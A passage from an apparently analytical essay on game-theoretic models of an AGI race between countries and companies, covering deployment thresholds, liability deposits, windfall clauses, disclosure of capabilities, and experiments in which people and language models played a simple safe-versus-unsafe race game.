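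Suppose instead that a government has no probability it can defend. If the rival holds back, the government can avoid the disaster by holding back too, so maximin and minimax regret both favour doing so, as they did in the earlier example. If the rival races, the government cannot avoid the disaster, and both rules favour racing, though maximin does so only in the stricter form that breaks ties.

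Two cautious governments that know nothing about the chance of disaster are therefore in a stag hunt. They only need to believe that disaster is possible, even if unlikely, and that it would do more harm than winning would do good. Not knowing what AGI will bring makes it easier for them to hold back together than if they were sure the danger was small.

But governments may form different estimates from the same evidence. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first table, and we put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent while the rival puts it at 5 per cent. We would hold back if the rival did, but the rival prefers to race whatever we do. If we know this, we will race too, so the more optimistic side decides the outcome.

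Abraham and colleagues left such differences out of their model, but their advice to governments accounts for them. They think coordination requires common knowledge of the dangers, which means that each side sees the danger, knows that the other sees it, and knows that the other knows this. A treaty between two governments that both privately feared AGI might fail if each believed the other did not.

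The 15 per cent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is uncertain too. At that risk, with evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything and low uncertainty about who will win, both can pause in equilibrium if a disaster is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The threshold rises to 2.9 times if racing carries a 5 per cent risk and falls to 0.6 times at 30 per cent. These differences may not matter if disaster means extinction, which could easily be more than three times as bad as winning is good, but the choice to race could depend on them if disaster means a recoverable accident.

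## When rivals stop if a disaster would strike them all

A side that is about to deploy a dangerous system can still decide to wait, so if a disaster would strike both rivals and be bad enough, we might expect both to stop. Two models of timing give different results. In Tan's model, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. If that is right, premise 2, that someone will build AGI whatever we do, could be true even if everyone expected to be worse off. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, rivals stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous. If that is right, a rival may stop because we do.

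### How the disaster drops out

In Tan's model, two countries compete to be the first to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, D the cost of a disaster to each country, and q the chance that the system is safe. If it is safe, the loser gets a share S of the prize and the leader keeps the rest. If it isn't, both countries suffer the disaster. The leader can expect

(1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I,

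and the follower can expect

SqV − (1 − q)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. As long as S is below one half, the country prefers to lead once V is above

I/((1 − 2S)q).

Tan expects the loser of an AGI race to get almost nothing, so let S be 0. If deploying costs 1 and the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, each country deploys once the prize reaches 2. But the leader can expect to gain from deployment only if V is above

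(I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q),

which is 12 if a disaster costs 10, and 102 if it costs 100.

Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose the prize is 5 and each country loses 10 in a disaster. The leader expects 2.5 − 5 − 1 = −3.5 and the follower expects −5, so each country would rather lead, even though the leader expects a loss. For the two countries together, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is above 22, or above 202 if each loses 100 in a disaster. So a country that waited until it expected a gain for itself would still deploy too early for both.

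The condition Tan prints for this region to exist doesn't follow from his thresholds. It contains V, which appears in neither of them. Comparing the thresholds directly gives

(1 − S)I < (1 − 2S)(I + (1 − q)D),

which simplifies to

D > SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)).

A disaster of any size creates the region if the loser gets nothing, but the disaster's harm must exceed 4 if the loser gets 40 per cent of the prize. Tan's main conclusion still holds after the correction, because a larger D still widens the gap.

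Tan lets the value of the prize fluctuate at random, as economists do in models of investment. But as he points out, neither threshold depends on this volatility, because each country only compares leading with following at a given moment. Two countries that could predict the value of the prize exactly would deploy at the same threshold as two that couldn't, so the result doesn't support the argument that unpredictability is a reason to race. Tan also doesn't calculate the value of the option to wait, which he leaves for future research. His claim that waiting is worth almost nothing comes from what he assumes about the rival.

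Many people hope that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would frighten countries into cooperating. Tan predicts that it would have little effect unless it led to new rules, because a higher estimate of D leaves the threshold at 2. But a warning shot could also lower people's estimate of q. If they thought that a system had only a 25 per cent chance of being safe, the threshold would rise to 4. Countries would deploy a little later, but would expect to gain only from a prize above 34, so the suicide region would be much wider.

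Safety research has the opposite effect. If it raised q to 90 per cent and a disaster meant a loss of 10, countries would deploy at 1.1 and expect a gain at anything above 2.2, so little of the region would remain.

### What the rival does if we wait

The disaster cancels out only if we face the same chance of it when we wait. That requires the rival to deploy when we would have, with a system as unsafe as ours. The table changes this assumption and keeps Tan's other numbers, with nothing for the loser and 0 for each country if nobody deploys.

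| If we wait, the rival | We deploy above, if a disaster costs 10 | We deploy above, if a disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys at once, equally unsafely | 2 | 2 |
| Is 90% likely to do so, and otherwise never deploys | 3 | 12 |
| Deploys later, when its system is 60% likely to be safe | 4 | 22 |
| Is 50% likely to deploy at once, and otherwise never deploys | 7 | 52 |
| Never deploys | 12 | 102 |

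The size of the disaster matters in every row except the first. If the loss from a disaster is 100, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival would hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12.

The first row is an extreme case. American models have led Chinese ones by seven months on average, so a Chinese rival would probably deploy some time after the United States could have. The later system might not be any safer, since the rival could spend those months catching up instead of testing. But the United States would at least have that time to learn something or reach an agreement.

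If both countries can wait, the suicide region is a stag hunt. Suppose again that the prize is worth 5 and a disaster means a loss of 10, and that each country has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy. Each gets 0 if both wait and expects −4.25 if both try. A country that deploys alone expects −3.5 and leaves the other with −5. A country should therefore wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 18 per cent likely to wait. If a disaster means a loss of 100, this threshold falls to 1.5 per cent. A larger disaster widens the region, but it also makes it much easier for two countries in the region to both wait.

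Tan would probably answer that this possibility no longer exists when his model begins. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, in which countries are still deciding whether to race. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and each side expects the other to accelerate by default.

Tan also contrasts AGI with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, where a country that waits survives, as long as both sides can retaliate. He finds that a larger disaster does deter a first strike in that case. With the same numbers, his formula for a first strike gives thresholds of 12 and 102, the same as in the last row of the table. So the two cases differ only in what he expects the other side to do if we wait. He accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from deploying would again ask whether deployment was worthwhile, but he thinks this would last only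 until the rival came close.

### Two firms that can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two rival firms push a technology before they stop. Each firm advances at the same steady speed until it stops for good, and each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on the leading firm's progress. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

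Suppose one firm has just stopped. If the other continues a little longer, its later profits will all be slightly higher, but a disaster may wipe them out. It should continue as long as the proportional gain in profit is greater than the chance of disaster. For example, another month that raises profits by 2 per cent is worth a 1 per cent chance of disaster but not a 3 per cent chance.

To see how this works, suppose that the firms share a fixed market and that a firm's profit is

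x/(x + y),

where x is one plus the number of years it has spent in the race and y is the same for its rival. Let the disaster rate be 0.05 a year. The proportional gain from advancing is

y/(x(x + y)).

When the firms are level, this is 1/(2x), which falls to 0.05 when x is 10, after nine years in the race. A firm that sees its rival stop at that point will stop too. Both firms know this, so each can stop without fearing that the other will pull ahead, and the race can't go on past year nine.

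The lower limit assumes a firm whose rival never advanced, so y is 1. After three years, when x is 4, the firm's gain falls to 0.05. A rival that has advanced gives the firm more reason to continue, so the race lasts at least three years. For example, if one firm stopped in year four, the other would continue until late in year seven. The leading firm therefore stops between years three and nine, by which time the cumulative chance of disaster is between 14 and 36 per cent.

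| Disaster rate per year | Years before the leading firm stops | Cumulative chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.6 to 24 | 11% to 38% |
| 0.05 | 3 to 9 | 14% to 36% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 15% to 26% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike Tan's countries, these firms respond to danger, and if the technology is dangerous enough they never start. But a safer technology doesn't make the race much safer, because the firms develop it further.

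They also gain nothing by taking the risk. If both advance for nine years, each still has half of the market, as it did at the beginning. Two firms that could decide jointly would never start this race. Real AI does bring new benefits as it improves, so some advance would be worthwhile. But rivals that eventually stop don't necessarily stop at a sensible point.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the disaster rate. Suppose instead that the rate is either 0.01 or 0.09 a year, and that the firms at first think the two equally likely. The average is still 0.05, but each year without a disaster makes the lower rate more likely. By year nine the firms would estimate the rate at about 0.036, so they would keep racing. The race could then last about 22 years, with a 53 per cent chance of disaster over that time. Outcome uncertainty prolongs the race in this example because survival reassures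 the firms, but as a group they still gain nothing from racing. An advocate could use the example to explain why rivals keep racing, but it doesn't give rivals a good reason to race.

A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. If the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' current profits are all low, the firms race. If these are at an intermediate level, the firms may either race or hold a slower pace, and if they are high, only the slower pace is an equilibrium. Greater danger again encourages restraint, as do higher current profits, because the firms have more to lose.

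### Slow detection and low trust

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange to introduce *Racing to Ruin*. The two men describe a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others will. But a chief executive risks little by favouring a pause that he doesn't expect to happen, so the remarks are weak evidence of what either company would do.

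Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens if each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. In their main example, the disaster rate is 1 a year, so a race would last about a year on average. If each firm could immediately see the other stop, both would stop at once. For a firm that now earns 1 a year, the outcome is worth 10 if both stop, 1.2 if both race until disaster strikes, and 0.7 if it stops and its rival never notices.

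In this example, both firms can race forever only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. That is far longer than the race is likely to last, so slow detection alone poses little threat here. If news arrives faster than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though each may keep racing for a while in the hope that the other will stop first.

Low trust does more damage. Suppose news takes two years on average to arrive, and each firm thinks its rival may be one that never stops, whatever it learns. If each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 per cent, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. Between about 9 and 17 per cent, two willing firms may both stop at once or both race for ever. Above 17 per cent, stopping first becomes worthwhile for a firm if its rival seems likely enough to keep racing until it hears that the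 firm has stopped. At 50 per cent, the probability that two willing firms both race for ever is at most about 4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because the technology is so dangerous that racing is worth very little. If the disaster rate were 0.6 a year instead of 1, neither firm would ever stop unless it thought its rival was at least 38 per cent likely to be willing to stop too. As in the stag hunts with a single choice, rivals need more trust when the danger is smaller.

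Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can make firms less likely to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, two willing firms may stop together, because waiting to see what the other does is too risky. If the news arrives sooner, each firm would rather keep racing until it knows the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again only when the news takes less than about seven months, because it is then worth stopping first. This happens only when trust is low, so it is not a general argument against monitoring, but it does mean that governments that deeply distrust each other may gain little from slow or partial checks.

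### Why the two models disagree

In Tan's model, countries ignore the disaster because they can't prevent it. If we wait, the rival deploys anyway and the chance of disaster stays the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can end the danger, because a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too. Swapping these assumptions swaps the results. If Tan's rival waited whenever we did, we would deploy only above 12 or 102. If Fudenberg and Koh's rival never stopped, racing would be worth 1.2 to us and stopping 0.7, so we would race until the disaster came.

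Tan's cancellation also appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model if they assume instead that a technology stays dangerous after the firms stop improving it. A firm then faces the existing danger whether or not it stops, so only the increase in danger from further progress counts against continuing. If the disaster rate stayed at 0.05 a year for ever, the firms sharing a fixed market would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

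Fear of disaster therefore does less to restrain the race if the danger comes mostly from systems that companies already run. Stopping removes the danger of training new systems, but much less of the danger from existing ones. Gan includes both kinds of danger in his model and assumes, without measurements, that each contributes half of the total at full speed.

*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that a stop is permanent, whereas an AI company that stops training could start again the following month. Fudenberg and Koh say that their upper limit would no longer hold if firms could resume. Threats to restart could prolong the race, but they could also support an agreement to stop early, since each firm would know that if it broke the agreement, the other would resume racing.

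Gan's model gives a result between the other two, because each of his three labs can remove only its own share of the danger by slowing down. Gan calculates how much another month of delay must lower the cumulative risk to be worthwhile. Under a shared rule, it must lower the risk by about 0.25 percentage points (an approximation that works for small risks). A lab in the race would choose to slow down only if a month's delay by all three labs lowered the risk by at least 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from the danger that falls on other labs, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. So even where the shared disaster doesn't cancel out, a large prize can outweigh most of it.

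Neither of the opposing models fits AI closely. Tan's model assumes the rival will certainly deploy immediately, but nobody can be that sure about a real rival. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes firms can stop permanently and visibly, which no AI company can currently do reliably. Which result is closer to the truth depends mainly on how the rival would respond to our restraint. This is rival uncertainty, and not knowing what AGI will bring doesn't tell us how the rival would respond.

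### Making the deployer pay

If the disaster cancels because it falls on both sides, a government could restore its effect by adding a cost that falls only on the side that deploys. Tan proposes a private liability for this purpose. In his model, it multiplies the chance that the system is unsafe. With nothing for the loser, a country deploys once the prize reaches

(I + (1 − q) × liability)/q.

In the earlier example, where a disaster does 10 units of harm to each side, a liability of 10 raises the threshold from 2 to 12, where the leader breaks even if we ignore the liability. A liability of 20 raises it to 22, where the two countries together break even. Tan calls this the double liability rule, because the payment has to be twice the harm a disaster does to each side. At 22, the deploying country still expects to lose 5 once it counts the liability, but it also expects to lose 5 by waiting,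 since Tan still assumes that the rival will then deploy.

Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so Tan wants developers to put up the money in advance, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and to forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. The developer would lose this deposit whether or not a disaster followed, so it would deter more than the liability in his formula, which is owed only after a disaster. In the example, a deposit of 10 would be enough to raise the threshold for uncertified deployment to 22.

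Tan acknowledges that no developer could deposit the value of everything human extinction would destroy. He thinks liability would work best for severe but survivable accidents. Smaller deposits would still help, since even a liability of 5 raises the threshold from 2 to 7. He also argues that deterring survivable accidents would reduce the risk of extinction, because both would come from the same failure to align a system with human goals.

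Certifiers rely on tests to judge whether a system is safe. If nobody can predict what AGI will do, they would have to either refuse every system or approve some that they don't understand. Liability also needs someone to enforce it. A government can require a deposit from companies in its own country, but no authority could take one from both the United States and China. If only one of them imposed liability on its own developers, those developers would slow down, but the other side would still have its reasons to hurry.

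### Sharing the prize

Giving the loser more can also change the result. If a rival's success still leaves us with something, we have less reason to reach AGI first. The table shows the effect in Tan's model when a disaster causes a loss of 10.

| Loser's share of the prize | Each country deploys above | The leader expects a gain above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
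| 45.5% | 22 | 22 |

At a share of about 45.5 per cent, each country deploys only when leading would benefit it and deployment would benefit the two countries combined. If a disaster causes a loss of 100, the share has to be 49.5 per cent. Smaller shares delay deployment but don't always narrow the suicide region. A share of 25 per cent slightly widens it, because the leader also keeps less of the prize and so needs a larger prize to break even.

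Giving the loser a small share of the prize does much more to encourage waiting if the rival might wait too. With a prize of 5 and nothing for the loser, we would wait only if we thought the rival was at least 18 per cent likely to wait. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, 3 per cent is enough. So the shares don't have to be nearly equal if the two sides trust each other at least a little.

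Companies could share the prize through a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company that signs one promises to donate a large share of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes. The losing companies wouldn't receive the money, but they might still prefer this to the winner keeping it all.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to an earlier model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company has a level of ability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

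Suppose two companies know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each values a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own. The leader can set its care at 0.4. To win, the follower would have to lower its own care to 0.2, so winning would be worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, also 0.2. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would overtake it. The race therefore has a 60 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

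Now suppose both companies sign a windfall clause before the race, and each values a donation to good causes 70 per cent as much as money it keeps. If they pledge about 68 per cent of the prize, losing becomes 80 per cent as good as winning. The leader can then be fully careful without tempting the follower to overtake it. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.8, and the follower's from 0.2 to about 0.64. Both gain, even though the winner gives away most of the prize, because the pledge makes a disaster much less likely.

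Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing the clause, and gain more when the race is more dangerous. In a moderately dangerous race between two companies with no clear leader yet, both would gain even by pledging the whole prize, if they valued a donation at least about 60 per cent as much as money they kept. That threshold is lower when there are more companies or when they dislike losing more. The clause can take effect only when every competitor has signed, so no company is bound before its rivals are.

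Bova and colleagues also argue that the pledge is credible, because companies that learn their position during the race would usually still want it. But the winner may no longer want it once the race is over and the danger has passed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with AGI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If being first brings a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could make the winner pay. So the pledge would be hardest to enforce in a winner-takes-all race, where sharing would also do the most good.

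In Gan's model, weakening the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe more than making each lab count all the danger from its own research, as full liability might do. In his main scenario, the chance falls from 75 to 12 per cent if the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 33 per cent if each lab counts all the danger. Since the 75 per cent isn't an estimate, the order of these results matters more than their size.

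Gan also finds that if labs published every advance immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some research private, and what they did publish would also help foreign rivals.

Countries would find sharing harder than companies would. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize, as it can with profits. A country can share medicines, revenue or access to AI services, but would be reluctant to give a rival nearly half of a military advantage. Frelinger and Mueller's plan for withstanding a rival's success would also leave the loser with something, without relying on the winner to keep a promise.

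## Not knowing how far the rival has got

Most of the rivals in these models know how strong the other side is, but real developers and governments hide much of their work. This secrecy can look like another reason to hurry, because if we can't tell how close a rival is to AGI, perhaps we should assume that it is very close. Uncertainty about a rival's progress is different from uncertainty about what AGI will bring, though people often confuse them because both leave us not knowing what is coming. A spy who stole a rival's research plans could learn much about how close the rival is to AGI, but almost nothing about what AGI will bring.

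### Teams that choose how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the danger of a race depends on what the teams know about one another. Bova and colleagues later added their windfall clause to this model.

As in their version, each team's score is its ability minus its safety level (s, from 0 to 1), the team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is also the chance that everyone avoids a disaster. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.

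A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks even a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with haste. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions always beats one that takes all of them. If μ is 2, a team much more able than its rival can be completely safe and still win.

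Suppose that there are two teams, that e is 1 and μ is 2, and that neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The gain equals the cost when

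s = μ/(2e),

which is 1 in this example. Both teams choose complete safety, and there is no disaster.

If each team knows its own ability, x, but not its rival's, it chooses

s = x/(1 + e),

which here is half its ability. A weak team seldom wins, so it has little to lose by taking risks. An able team usually wins, so it has more reason to make its victory safe.

If each team knows both teams' abilities, the leader is again as careful as it can be without tempting the follower to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so when e is 1, its safety level equals its lead.

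The table gives the chance of disaster for several pairs of teams.

| Abilities of the two teams | Teams know neither | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 55% | 20% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0 | 33% | 42% |

Two able teams of similar ability are fairly careful until they learn how close they are. Teams that are far apart become safer when they find out, but this doesn't make up for the added danger from close pairs. When each team knows only its own ability, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, since a weak team would lose to an able one. When each knows both abilities, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, which happens more often than both being weak. If μ is 10, the average chance of disaster is about 1 per cent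 when teams know only their own ability and about 10 per cent when they know both.

Knowing the rival's ability can also lower the chance of disaster. If e and μ are both 0.5, that chance is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own ability, 67 per cent when each also knows the rival's, and 50 per cent when they know neither. The risk can also rise with the number of teams. When e is 1, μ is 2 and no team knows any team's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five.

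Comparing teams that know only their own ability with teams that also know their rival's shows the effect of rival uncertainty. Between bitter rivals in a race where ability counts for a lot, not knowing how far the other side has got makes both sides more careful on average. Someone who wants to hurry because a rival is secretive would expect the opposite. Teams that don't even know their own ability are a different case, because they also face race uncertainty. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to this case, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Developers have probably learned a good deal about their own abilities since then.

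These teams are uncertain about each other's abilities, but they all know the true range, so none is badly misinformed. A real government may badly misjudge its rival. A leader with an ability of 1.5 that mistook a rival's ability of 0.3 for 1.3 would choose a safety level of 0.2, although it could have been completely safe and still won.

### When disclosure makes a race safer

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores of k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

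1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5 and 88 per cent if it is 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model. The rest of the set-up is nearly the same as in that model, including the three cases for what the states know.

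Cutting corners on safety does less to improve a state's chance of winning when luck plays a larger part. Suppose that two states know they are equally able and that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The formula implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is zero if m is 2 or less, 60 per cent if m is 5, and 80 per cent if m is 10. When the higher score always wins, neither state takes any precautions.

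Luck also changes the effect of disclosure. States still compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. But close rivals quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls, because neither can be sure of winning by cutting safety a little more. States that know only their own ability respond more slowly, and the weak ones go on taking risks. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and abilities of up to 1.44, disclosure makes the race safer if m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Armstrong and colleagues had found that disclosure is more dangerous between bitter enemies, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this depends on the race being decisive. In both models, states are safest when they don't know even their own ability.

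Their article also covers the case where the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If the winner and loser matter equally to overall safety and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about anyone's ability take only 55 per cent of the precautions they would take if only the winner mattered, unless they would choose complete safety anyway.

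Disclosing a wide gap in capabilities may not calm very hostile rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that know each other's capabilities and decide when to deploy a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't deploy unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap raises the risk when the states are very hostile.

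They also apply their model to the competition in the 1950s to build long-range nuclear missiles, as an example of a race that secrecy made worse. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that reliable disclosure might have prevented the race.

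The dates make this doubtful, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and so built most of them after finding out that it was ahead. The example is better evidence of what a false disclosure can do, which the model leaves out. A similar mistake influenced the race for the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of such a bomb seriously, but he said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

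Sputnik fits the model better. Before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. The launch showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States put up its own four months later.

Whether disclosure would make the race to AGI safer therefore depends partly on how decisive a small lead would be. Among AI companies, small leads have settled very little so far, since a new model has taken first place every few weeks. On that evidence, telling rivals more about one another's capabilities would probably do more good than harm. If developers came to believe that one more training run would decide everything, the same disclosure could make close rivals abandon their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated talk of rapid and certain progress can add to the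 danger by itself, because states that believe it will expect haste to pay. (They are concerned with how capable a rival is. Knowing whether it has stopped is a separate matter.)

### How people and language models raced

These results assume that everyone calculates correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a simple race online for money, in pairs, with each person running an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe step, which moved their company forward by 1.0, and an Unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5. An Unsafe step also earned more immediately. It paid 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

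The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied companies shared it. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of its steps that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

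Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a single Unsafe step could be very tempting. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe will tie and get 59 each. If one of them takes one Unsafe step, she wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it, so she can expect about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, and found no difference in how often the two groups chose Unsafe. Players' scores on a test of general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group. Its members seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

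The rival's last choice mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the round before. The paper's title rests on weaker evidence. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an Unsafe step were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely significant, and it wasn't significant in an analysis that ignored the players' first choices. Among players who had just taken an Unsafe step, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to take another. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they point out that the patterns don't establish causes.

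The players could see each other's past steps, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment is closest to the case in which each team knows both teams' abilities. It doesn't test what people do when a rival's position is hidden. But it does suggest another way disclosure can add to the danger, because people who see a rival cutting corners may cut corners too. By the same reasoning, a visibly careful rival might encourage others to be careful.

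In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, but its choices followed no clear pattern, whereas people responded mainly to what their rival had just done.

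The models also played much more uniformly than people. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns. The human players showed all 11, while the Claude Opus 5 players showed only two. Claude's choices depended almost entirely on the maximum risk. It nearly always chose Unsafe when that risk was low and almost never when it was high. Telling the models to act as a cautious or a bold executive changed the share of Unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

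A language model can also choose a step without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. The results are therefore weak evidence about what an AI adviser would recommend in a real race, but they suggest that two governments using different models might get very different advice, and that small changes in an official's wording of the question could change the answer.

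### A setback for one company or a disaster for all

In this game, one company's haste endangers only that company. The rule comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models teams that copy whichever way of playing earns more. Suppose that unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, that an unsafe team has a chance p of losing everything, and that the race is short, so nearly all the reward comes from the final prize. If both teams are safe, each can expect half the prize. If both are unsafe, they finish sooner, so their half is worth 1.5 times as much per unit of time, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both teams therefore do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when p is above one third.

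An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, its expected prize per unit of time is 0.25 if it is safe and 1.125(1 − p) if it is unsafe, where p is the risk of unsafe work. It does better by being safe only if p is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the teams drift into unsafe work, although all of them would prefer everyone to be safe. Below 33 per cent, they are all better off hurrying, and a rule that slowed them down would harm them. In a long race, where teams earn more along the way than from the final prize, safe work can prevail at much lower risks.

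Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a similar model to their experiment. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, the standard version of that model predicts that players choose Unsafe about 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. The human players behaved almost identically at the two risk levels. The model comes close to their results only if players mostly ignore which strategy has the higher payoff, so it explains little about why people chose as they did.

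The effect of falling behind may come partly from the game's rules. A company that finishes behind can't suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can take Unsafe steps and collect the higher payments without risk. In a race where a disaster would harm everyone, the loser would also suffer from the winner's haste and would have less reason to be reckless.

Sharing the danger would not necessarily make players more careful, though. Suppose that the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the race lasts nine rounds, and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who is always safe earns 5.4 for certain. A player who copies the rival ties with it and has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 68, which is worth 6.8 on average. If the rival's setback also wiped out the safe player's earnings, being safe would be worth only 0.54 on average, so there would be more reason to copy the rival. Similarly, the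 shared disaster in Tan's model doesn't affect a country's choice when waiting can't prevent it.

Han and colleagues report that their thresholds stay the same when the racers share the setbacks. But in a short race, a safe team competing with an unsafe one gets almost nothing anyway, so it has little left to lose from a shared setback. The result may not hold for a country that could tolerate losing the race but not the disaster. People might also hesitate to take a step that would harm someone else, and a game in which players risk only their own payoffs can't test whether they would.

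The experiment is reasonable evidence that people respond to what a rival does, but it is a poor measure of how much risk they would accept on everyone's behalf.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

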